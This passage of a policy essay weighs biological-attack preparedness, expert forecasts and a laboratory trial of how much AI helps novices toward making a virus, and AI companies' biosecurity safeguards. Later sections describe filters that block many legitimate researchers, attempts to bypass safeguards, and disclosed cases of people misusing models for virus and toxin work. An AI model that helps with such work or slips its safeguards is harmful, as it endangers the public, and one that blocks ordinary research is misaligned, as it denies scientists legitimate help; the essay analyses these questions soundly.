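Either measure is enough to deter the attacker who fears retaliation. The other attacker would still find the attack worth the effort unless resilience cut the harm by more than 70 percent. But if that attack goes ahead, resilience still halves the harm, so much of its value does not depend on deterrence.

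### COVID-19 as a test of the warning system

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat the pandemic as a stress test of American disease monitoring. The system relied on three assumptions that proved wrong: sick people would turn up at clinics before a disease had spread widely, tests for known diseases would be enough, and other countries would report outbreaks promptly. By late January 2020 the virus was probably spreading in several American cities, weeks before health authorities acted. Different agencies held different pieces of the evidence, and nobody could put them together.

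The United States and South Korea detected their first cases on the same day, 20 January, and their laboratories had the same technology. American rules at first kept university and commercial laboratories from using their own tests on patients without emergency authorisation, while contamination spoiled the official test. South Korea already had a procedure for authorising tests in an emergency, and it contained its first outbreak without a national lockdown.

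Sewage gave useful early warning of COVID-19, with traces of the virus appearing four to seven days before confirmed cases surged. When infections double every three and a half days, as they did in Britain in March 2020, they grow two- to fourfold in that time. A government that acted on the signal immediately would therefore face a quarter to a half as many infections as one that waited for the surge. But acting immediately is difficult, and British ministers failed to do so that spring.

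For detection, the plan mainly proposes a permanent national monitoring system, centred on wastewater, that looks for unfamiliar pathogens as well as known ones. The government would set the standards, and companies would run the system under five- to ten-year contracts. A trust fund would pay for it and automatically release more money when an outbreak passed an agreed threshold, the kind of trigger officials lacked in 1976.

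The fund is meant to prevent the usual rise and fall in spending. War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, reports that funding for state public health laboratories rose from about $20 million in 2001 to $200 million in 2003, after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists. It then fell to about $70 million by 2008. In 2025, the federal health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, though a court ordered it to restore some of the money.

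Ashish Jha, who wrote on detection for the plan, has a commercial interest in that area. He co-founded BioRadar, a company working on early warning of biological threats, according to his biography on the website of Indiaspora, a network for people of Indian origin. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason to award contracts through open competition, as the plan recommends.

### Attribution, response and supply chains

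Attribution has been slow. Investigators took about seven years to name a suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, and the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. Software may help. In a 2020 contest, a program matched pieces of engineered DNA to the laboratory that made them in about 82 percent of cases. But it named the wrong laboratory almost one time in five, which is too often to justify retaliation without other evidence.

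Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want to turn this research into a permanent government service. They also want police, intelligence agencies and health officials to practise sharing samples and information before they need to. They would strengthen the United Nations procedure for investigating alleged use of biological and chemical weapons, which they say nobody has used for a biological attack.

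For the response, the plan includes a reserve of laboratories, computing power and factories. It is modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines have promised aircraft to the military since 1951 in exchange for regular government business. The military has activated the fleet three times. Biotechnology companies would similarly set aside perhaps 10 percent of their capacity. Germany and the European Union already reserve vaccine production lines, but the proposed reserve would also cover the design and testing of treatments.

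The plan also calls for keeping hospitals ready to run clinical trials and building a civilian system to deliver medicines and protective equipment. Operation Warp Speed depended on the armed forces for much of this work, but they might be busy elsewhere if a biological attack were part of a war.

The proposals on supply chains are mostly about China, which makes many of the ingredients in American medicines. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the government to map this dependence and subsidise production at home, with a law modelled on the 2022 act that subsidised semiconductor factories. They also want the United States to buy more from allies and hold talks with China about reducing biological risks.

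This part of the plan is industrial policy as well as biosecurity. Domestic production is not automatically reliable. In 2021, contamination at an American plant spoiled Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Several suppliers in different places would protect against more kinds of failure than moving all production home.

### What changes when people cause the outbreak

An attacker who adapts to a government's preparations changes which preparations are worth buying. Imagine two diseases, A and B, each of which would kill 1,000 people in an unprepared country. Nine out of ten natural outbreaks are of A. For the same money, the government can either reduce deaths from A to 100 and do nothing about B, or reduce deaths from each disease to 400. A natural outbreak would kill an average of 190 people under the first choice and 400 under the second, so a government facing only natural outbreaks should concentrate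 on A. But an attacker who knows this and can choose freely will use B, which would kill 1,000 people under the first choice and 400 under the second.

Maximin makes more sense against an opponent, who may adapt to the defences, than against nature. But real attackers have limited skill, money and information, and a planner who assumes they can do anything will end up with the kind of scenario that Arnold and Mauroni (2026) criticise in *Possible Is Not Plausible*. They think nightmare scenarios have come to dominate policy on unconventional weapons.

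Past frequencies are also less useful here. The 2001 letters killed five people, and there have been far too few attacks to estimate return periods as researchers have done for natural epidemics. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues explain the small number partly by the fact that the states most capable of making biological weapons have mostly chosen not to use them, while the people most eager to use them have mostly lacked the ability. They fear that AI is weakening this pattern. If they are right, the low death toll so far is little comfort, but it also can't be used to estimate how large the new risk is, and experts' estimates vary widely.

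In a natural outbreak, doctors can treat patients without knowing where the disease came from. After an attack, the government also has to stop the attacker from striking again and decide whether to retaliate. A false alarm is also more dangerous when an attack is suspected. The one in 1976 led to unnecessary vaccinations, but wrongly accusing another country could lead to war.

Secrecy makes all of this harder. Public health depends on sharing information quickly. Chinese scientists released the first genomes of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, within 48 hours of obtaining them, which let researchers elsewhere start work on tests and vaccines. But after a suspected attack, police want to protect evidence and intelligence agencies want to protect their sources. Officials with a secret warning might be unable to tell hospitals what to look for, or why. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues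 propose a security-cleared team in the health department, so at least some people can see both the public health information and the secret information.

Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence, because a defence can only discourage attackers who know about it. But publishing the defence's gaps could help attackers, so the argument for openness behind the Global Health Security Index is stronger for natural outbreaks than for attacks.

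### Which lessons carry over

Many defences work the same way however an outbreak started. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, argues that the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses is the "cornerstone" of defence against biological risks from AI, supplemented by a few AI-specific measures. Kaelber, who uses AI in bioengineering research, expects the near-term danger to resemble threats planners already know. The table sorts the main lessons of COVID-19 by how well they apply to a deliberate outbreak.

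| Lesson from COVID-19 | Does it apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor for outbreaks all the time | Yes | Early warning helps whatever the cause |
| Keep protective equipment ready | Yes | It can work before anyone has identified the pathogen |
| Clean indoor air | Yes, for airborne diseases | Filters and ventilation do not depend on a diagnosis |
| Be ready to make new vaccines quickly | Yes | Flexible factories can switch to a new target |
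| Stockpile particular medicines | In part | An attacker may take the stockpile into account |
| Share data openly and at once | In part | Investigators may need to keep some of it secret |
| Rely on cooperation between countries | In part | One of them may be responsible |
| Treat the COVID-19 death toll as the worst case | No | Natural pandemics have already been worse |
| Expect essential workers to keep working | No | They may face a much greater risk of death |

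Cleaner air is the simplest example of a defence that works without identifying the pathogen. If the air in a room is well mixed and nothing else removes airborne particles, their concentration is inversely proportional to the rate at which clean air enters. Raising that rate from two room volumes an hour to six cuts the concentration by two-thirds, whatever the particles contain. Cleaner air also reduces colds and influenza, so the building's owner benefits from the spending even if no pandemic comes. It does not protect against diseases that spread through food or insects.

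The last row is easy to overlook because essential services held up fairly well in 2020. COVID-19 was much less dangerous to people of working age than to the old, and nurses, lorry drivers and power station staff mostly kept working. If a disease killed a large share of working-age adults, many of these workers might reasonably stay at home, and the breakdown of essential services could cause further deaths. Protective equipment for essential workers may therefore be more valuable than COVID-19 suggests. The 1918 influenza killed many young adults, so the same risk is a reason to prepare for natural pandemics too.

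### Pandemic preparation as AI safety

The economist Alex Tabarrok made the case for shared defences in a short essay in September 2026, *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*. Tabarrok (2026) argues that AI makes pandemics more likely and preparation therefore more valuable. Companies' safeguards may stop some misuse, but they also burden legitimate researchers and may not cover models outside the control of large companies. He thinks governments should accept that AI will increase the power of small groups and prepare for the consequences.

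Tabarrok expects AI to speed up the discovery of vaccines and treatments too, but warns that "faster science does not automatically mean faster defense". Institutions still have to test, make and distribute the products, and they may not keep pace with the technology.

He recommends wastewater monitoring, a pandemic trust fund, temporary partnerships like Operation Warp Speed, and a library of vaccines developed in advance. He also recommends prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, and plans for human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. He chose all six measures because they need little continuing attention from politicians, whom he does not expect to be unusually wise or farsighted.

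Tabarrok jokes that he already believed in these measures before the recent news about AI. This helps the argument because several of the measures look worthwhile for natural pandemics alone, though earlier belief can also be a warning sign, since people often find that a new danger supports their old opinions. A government can adopt those several measures without settling how much risk AI adds, and Arnold and Mauroni's complaint about nightmare scenarios has little force against them.

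Some items on the list suit natural outbreaks better than attacks. Challenge trials would be very hard to justify for a disease that killed many healthy young adults and had no treatment. A prediction market combines what many people know, but before an attack, the attackers know the most. Preparation does little to prevent attempted attacks except through deterrence, so it cannot replace efforts to prevent misuse.

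### Too slow, undeterred, or ready for the wrong disaster

Even a well-prepared country might respond too slowly. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, point out that AI tools can improve much faster than anyone can build physical defences. Even if governments achieved the goal of a vaccine within 100 days, a single infection would become about 400 million in that time if infections doubled every three and a half days. If other measures lengthened the doubling time to two weeks, it would become about 140. Real epidemics don't grow at a constant rate, but the comparison shows that a fast vaccine would be much less useful without monitoring, protective equipment and clean air to slow the spread until it was ready.

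It also shows why governments would need to build these things in advance. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants several layers of defence in place before anyone can demonstrate an AI-enabled weapon. Nobody knows how much defence would be enough. The American research organisation RAND (2025) has studied how the United States might withstand severe biological attacks, but calls the work "not precise or conclusive".

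Another objection is that deterrence will fail against people who do not fear retaliation. Sherwood-Randall partly accepts this. She told Goldsmith that lone attackers are harder to deter than states, which is partly why she emphasises the response so much. The essay *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* goes further, calling engineered weapons nearly impossible to deter, partly because they would be so hard to trace. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, from INSS at the American military's National Defense University, argues that defence alone deters less as more people acquire the capability, and that governments should also disrupt weapons programmes before they succeed.

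Sherwood-Randall made a stronger claim in the same interview, that the plan will not work as a deterrent unless the country carries out all of its parts. That is a serious problem for deterrence, because she also accepts that Congress may have to split the plan into several laws, and it could easily pass only some of them. It is much less of a problem for preparedness, because a wastewater network or a store of masks would save lives even if Congress rejected everything else.

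Societies also tend to prepare for a repeat of the last disaster, which sometimes works. Friends of Europe's *So we thought we understood resilience* presents South Korea's preparations after MERS as a model. Those preparations suited COVID-19 well because it was also a coronavirus disease, while Britain's influenza plan suited it badly. The United States began a monitoring network for biological attacks in 2003, but it played no part in detecting COVID-19 because it was designed to detect a different kind of event.

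A plan based on COVID-19 could fail in the same way. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues reduce this risk by calling for monitoring that does not depend on a list of known diseases and for factories that can make more than one product. They also recommend regular exercises with the companies in the reserve. These would be a good test of whether the plan works for other diseases, as long as the organisers don't base every exercise on a disease like COVID-19.

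## Forecasts and trials of what AI adds to pandemic risk

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues fear that AI will give the necessary skills to people who have wanted to cause an epidemic but didn't know how. There have been too few attacks to test this against the record, so researchers collect expert forecasts of the risk and run trials to measure how much AI helps people. In the largest survey, experts thought that better AI could make a human-caused epidemic five times as likely. In the largest laboratory trial, beginners with AI did no better overall than beginners without it, but the trial used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

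### The 2025 forecast

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who had done well in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would be able to do by early 2026.

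In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent assuming AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about laboratory problems. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median forecast was then 1.25 percent, but it fell to 0.4 percent if two safeguards were in place. Under the first, governments would require companies to keep control of their leading models and protect them against users who try to get around the restrictions. Under the second, the major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

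| Assumption | Chance in one year | Chance within ten years | Expected deaths a year, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about AI | 0.3 percent | 3.0 percent | 300 |
| AI matches the best team of virologists | 1.5 percent | 14.0 percent | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 percent | 11.8 percent | 1,250 |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4 percent | 3.9 percent | 400 |

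The experts gave only the first column of numbers, and only for 2028. The ten-year chances assume that the risk stays constant. Expected deaths are the annual chance multiplied by 100,000. This is a lower bound, because the forecast covers only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people.

The true expected toll could be much higher. If human-caused epidemics had the same fat tail that Marani and colleagues found in historical ones, and none killed more than 100 million people, the average toll would be about 1.6 million. A 1.5 percent annual chance of such an epidemic would then mean about 24,000 expected deaths a year. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a separate study based partly on modelling, estimates that AI could raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 percent and add 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies a similar average toll of about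 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

Even 24,000 deaths a year is about 1 percent of the 2.5 million that Madhav and colleagues expect from natural respiratory pandemics. The most extreme outcomes might be worse with an engineered pathogen than with natural diseases, but on these forecasts most of the danger still comes from natural pandemics.

The safeguards still look valuable. In the influenza scenario they cut the annual chance of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points, which saves at least 850 expected lives a year. At the $1.3 million per death that Glennerster, Snyder and Tan use, that is worth $1.1 billion a year, or almost $18 billion if the average epidemic kills 1.6 million. But governments have not required the leading models to stay under company control. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts models that anyone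 can download only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The 0.4 percent is therefore the forecast risk under a policy that nobody has fully adopted.

### Whether the risk is now 1.5 percent

Most of the experts expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. In April 2025, a few months after they answered, the institute and SecureBio, which tests AI models on biology, found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team of virologists. AI had probably met another of the 13 conditions.

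The experts' forecast for 2028 is not necessarily 1.5 percent now. They were imagining that AI had advanced several years faster than they expected, and they may have assumed that it would also be better at many other things, including helping someone with laboratory work. A model that passes the test but lacks those other abilities is less dangerous than the one they had in mind.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a second survey, which the institute ran after o3 had passed the test. The 77 respondents were asked about 2028, and their median answer was again 0.3 percent. The question was broader this time, covering accidents as well as attacks, and outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage even if fewer than 100,000 people died. Both o3's result and the broader question should have raised the estimate. The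 second group may have been more sceptical, since it contained a larger share of superforecasters, or it may have expected the safeguards that AI companies introduced in 2025 to reduce the risk somewhat.

### Probabilities for something that has hardly happened

Researchers who ask people for a probability first define the event precisely enough that people will later agree on whether it happened, which is why these questions specify a year and a death toll. They then collect each participant's estimate and usually report the median, so that a few extreme answers have little effect on the result.

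But the median doesn't show how much people disagree. In the second survey, a quarter of participants gave 0.005 percent or less and a quarter gave 1 percent or more, which is at least 200 times as high. If five forecasters said 0.005, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 5 percent, the median would be 0.3 percent, but the average would be 1.3 percent, with most of it coming from the 5 percent forecast. A planner who thinks any of the five could be right should use the average to calculate expected deaths.

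The disagreement matters less for some decisions. A chance of 0.005 percent a year is still five times the threshold British officials used for including a risk in their 2014 and 2016 assessments, although not every such epidemic would reach Britain.

Forecasters agree more when they have a historical record to start from. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen at 1 percent and biological risk experts put it at 0.85 percent. On other biological risks, the two groups' estimates differed by up to a factor of 100. But the expert group was small, with 14 people in the first survey and 7 in the last.

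The historical record reveals little about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic. The chance of seeing none in the past century would have been 74 percent if the annual risk were 0.3 percent, and still 22 percent if it were 1.5 percent. Nobody knows whether the past century was in fact free of them. If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, a forecaster who counts accidents should start from about 1 percent a year.

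Waiting to see which forecast was right doesn't work either. If 2028 passes without such a pandemic, as nearly all the forecasters expect, that will be consistent with both a 0.3 percent forecast and a 1.5 percent one. Each year without a pandemic should shift the odds in favour of the lower forecast by just over 1 percent. It would take 57 such years to double those odds, and by then AI would have changed too much for the answer to be useful.

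Researchers can score forecasters' answers to related questions that resolve sooner. One such question was when AI would match the virologists, and most participants gave a date that was years too late. Another was the result of a laboratory trial, where they overestimated AI.

### The trial of 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Seventy-six, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. For eight weeks the participants spent four hours a day attempting tasks that stood in for parts of the work of making a virus. Nobody taught them how, and the staff who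 assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three main tasks, compared with five in the group without AI (6.6 percent). The difference is well within chance. With only nine successes, the results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they found, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting that AI doubled the odds of success.

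The partial results are somewhat better for AI. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of the AI group succeeded in reaching the step. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, it makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models gave beginners a very large benefit.

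The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the AI companies fund, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The Forum had no authority over the design, and Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure in advance, which left little room to adjust the result.

The 77 forecasters in the second survey had estimated the success rates in advance. Their median forecast was 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 percent, while the superforecasters said 8 and 16 percent. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner, but the groups were too small to be sure that their forecasts really differed.

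Three months after the first survey, 65 participants answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The forecasts also moved much closer together. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, but the participants had seen one another's forecasts and may have moved towards the group without learning anything about the risk.

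### Why tests and laboratories disagree

AI has done far better on written tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that models first beat biologists with doctorates on its open-ended questions in 2024, and that by late 2025 the best scored almost 90 percent higher than experts on questions about failed experiments. Non-experts with AI also had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan as people using only the internet. Odds differ from probability, so if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 percent of the AI group would have, or 2.7 times the share.

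*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials of this kind since 2023. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A 2024 trial with 15 teams found no significant benefit from AI. In a 2026 study, 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate on written biology questions with AI as without it. Even with AI, they did worse than the models alone, so they did not make full use of the models' ability.

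Something similar probably happened in the laboratory. Experts write test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A beginner with a failed experiment has to work out which facts matter, ask about them, and notice if the answer is wrong. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, the people using AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

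Laboratory work is also a chain of steps, and most tests examine one step at a time. If a project has five steps and a beginner has a 60 percent chance of getting through each, the chance of finishing is about 8 percent. If an AI model raises the chance of getting through one step to 95 percent, the chance of finishing rises only to about 12 percent.

Some newer tests try to capture the untidiness of everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says that tests built from images and charts in scientific papers may miss failed experiments and conflicting observations. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading models the records of 20 real research projects and asked what to do next. The best model met about 41 percent of the criteria, which were based on the scientists' own decisions. The models interpreted past experiments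 well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but hadn't recognized that it was relevant. The scientists may sometimes have chosen badly, so a low score doesn't always mean the model was wrong.

Professional scientists report the same unevenness. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory.

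The UK AI Security Institute offers some evidence on the other side. It says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more did better. But the most determined people may both ask more questions and work harder, which could explain the link. On the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, they found no link between using AI more and doing better.

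### What a 2025 result says about the models of late 2026

The result should still hold for newer models if the beginners failed because they lacked manual skill, since better advice would not have helped them much, but it may already be out of date if they failed because the advice was bad.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with AI. In one task, they looked at a step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting that step right, of whom 12 (21 percent) went on to finish the task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used an approach that could work, which puts the success rate for the hands-on part as high as 41 percent.

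Sixty people in the AI group reached this step. If all of them had received good advice and 41 percent had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 may have been more capable to begin with, but it suggests that bad advice caused a good part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and are better at handling the badly written questions that beginners tend to ask.

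Results from outside biology also suggest that measurements of uplift go out of date quickly. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave people eight hours to make a computer program run faster. People using a newer model needed only about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with an older one. Laboratory work is unlikely to speed up as much, because cells take days to grow, whereas code can be tested in minutes.

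The newest independent evaluation, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026), calls OpenAI's latest flagship "highly capable" in biology but finds mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a sudden jump. Those earlier models were already well ahead of the ones in the 2025 trial.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of that trial with current models. The AI company Reflection describes a small later study in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but the participants only made plans on paper, and the result was not statistically significant. The study also compared Reflection's model with a competitor's, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet alone, so it could show no difference even if both models helped a great deal. Reflection has only begun laboratory trials.

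The 2025 result is still good evidence that laboratory work is hard for beginners, and the 6.6 percent success rate without AI should not have changed much. But the result is weak evidence of how much the models of late 2026 would help. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7 percent of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. They made those forecasts before anyone had shown how much of the failure came from bad advice, so the numbers may be too low. Any repeat could also be out of date by the time it is published. Hong and colleagues published six months after their trial ended, and by then the companies had newer models.

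Even a clear result would not translate directly into an estimate of risk. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) examines how far biological tests of AI are from an estimate of real danger. The second survey illustrates the gap. Participants imagined a repeat in which 25 percent of the AI group succeeded and 5 percent of the others did, a fivefold uplift. Their median forecast of a human-caused outbreak slightly more than doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. That would make sense if about a third of the risk came from people held back by a lack of skill, and the rest from accidents and people who already have the skill. The risk from the first group would grow fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, and the other 0.2 percent would stay the same.

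The division is only one way to explain their answer, but it shows that trials of beginners leave out people with some scientific training. These people can ask better questions and recognise bad advice, so they might gain more from AI than beginners do. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested them.

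## AI companies' biological safeguards and the search for triggers

AI companies release new models every few months, faster than researchers can test them in laboratory trials. The companies have to choose biological safeguards without knowing how much a model would help someone cause an epidemic. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each adopted stronger safeguards for a model because they could not rule out that it was dangerous. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, thinks governments also need to decide in advance what would make them act, and he has proposed three triggers.

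### How a threshold works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. In these voluntary policies, each company describes abilities that would make a model dangerous, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards it will use if a model reaches them. A threshold is a kind of trigger based on a model's performance in tests rather than an event in the outside world.

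OpenAI tracks biological and chemical ability as one of the categories in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model counts as "High" in this category if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The Decoder reports that OpenAI must secure such a model before releasing it.

Anthropic ranked its protections by AI Safety Level, or ASL. Until May 2025 it released every model under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds real-time filters on requests and answers, monitoring for attempts to bypass those filters, and more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model.

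### Two decisions without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, though it said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the ordinary protections only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Anthropic had decided that its previous model did not need ASL-3, but had warned that the next one might.

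OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system met its definition of High, but treated it as High anyway. Its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and several improvements that each look minor can together push a model over it. Eight successive increases of 8 percent, for example, compound to an increase of 85 percent. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary classification.

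The table compares this approach with a rule that waits for proof.

| What the tests show | Add safeguards only if danger is proved | Add safeguards unless danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| The model is clearly below the threshold | No | No |
| The results are unclear | No | Yes |
| The model is clearly above the threshold | Yes | Yes |

The rules differ only when the results are unclear, as they were for both models. Software companies can usually sell a product until someone shows that it is harmful. Here the companies put the burden of proof on themselves, much as drug makers must show that a new medicine is safe, but no regulator judged the evidence.

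Taken too far, this leads to the same problem as maximin, since nobody can completely rule out a disaster. But Anthropic's rule exempted models clearly below the threshold. There is also an expected-value argument for acting without proof. In the Forecasting Research Institute's influenza scenario, safeguards were worth at least $1.1 billion a year. If there were only a 10 percent chance that models had reached the ability in that scenario, the safeguards would still be worth about $110 million a year. That is only a rough guide, because the forecasters were judging government policies, including DNA screening, that covered many companies.

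Anthropic also wanted to practise using the protections before it needed them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Officials in 1976 did not have that option, because an injection cannot be undone. The laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit from AI for beginners, which suggests that the danger in 2025 may have been small. Calling the decisions mistaken for that reason would be outcome bias, because Anthropic made its decision before the trial began and OpenAI made its decision before the trial ended.

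### What the safeguards cost researchers

The biosecurity organisation NTI praised OpenAI's decision as a model for other developers, but left open whether the company could prevent misuse and still support beneficial work. Anthropic had accepted that its filters would sometimes block legitimate questions.

When dangerous users are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more honest people than dangerous ones. As an invented example, suppose a million people ask a model about biology and 100 of them intend harm. A filter that blocks 95 percent of the dangerous users and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others will block 95 dangerous people and about 10,000 honest ones. If it wrongly blocks only 0.1 percent, it will still block about 1,000 honest people, more than ten for every dangerous one.

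The companies have responded by giving vetted researchers more access than the public. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and offers its full biological abilities only to trusted organisations. OpenAI also started a programme in May 2026 to help trusted developers build defences against pandemics. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic does not offer the general public protein design and other research biology in its most capable model. Many new medicines depend on proteins, so this restriction affects useful research as well as dangerous work.

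Vetting reduces the burden of safeguards on scientists at well-known institutions, but it may do less for a student, a small company or a researcher in a country where the AI company offers no service. It also can't completely solve the security problem, since someone in a state weapons programme may have excellent scientific credentials.

Owens describes a RAND report that proposes extending tiered access to the biological data and specialised tools that universities now publish freely. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, wants large new projects to produce data for curing diseases, but wants only legitimate scientists to be able to use the datasets most open to misuse. Biology has benefited a great deal from open data, so decisions to restrict a dataset should depend on how much it would help an attacker, not just on whether someone could misuse it.

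### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has since revised it several times. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. It has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, shown here with OpenAI's.

| Threshold | What a model could do | What the company plans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
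| Anthropic, new weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection and response |
| OpenAI, High | Meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm | Secure the model before release |

Anthropic's upper threshold applies to disasters at least as large as COVID-19. This avoids the mistake of treating COVID-19 as the worst case, because an epidemic on the scale of 1918 would also count.

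Anthropic also weakened one of its promises in the February rewrite. It had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates the steps it expects to take regardless from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful companies pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. That is a real problem, but any company could use the same argument to excuse a weaker safeguard.

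Anthropic also says it can't specify in much detail which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold. It wants developers to make a strong overall case for safety instead. This is more honest than naming a test that may soon be out of date, but it makes the threshold less useful as a trigger, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether a model has crossed it.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, welcomes the new risk reports Anthropic must publish, but points out that they still rely largely on the company's own account. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to admit constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, though it worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Anthropic (2026) has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, the power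 to request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers.

OpenAI has kept its Preparedness Framework, and in May 2026 it added a document explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). Its safety practices are therefore no longer purely a matter of company policy. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model has been trained to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so the same request can get a different answer depending on who makes it.

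### Five cases of possible misuse

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Three involved research on viruses, two involved toxins or venoms, and none involved the company's most capable models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that, to the company's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

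The models helped more in some cases than in others. In one of the virus cases, Anthropic judged that the researcher had received only limited, mostly clerical help. In another, a user drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and used the cases to improve its safeguards. After one investigation, it also informed other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days.

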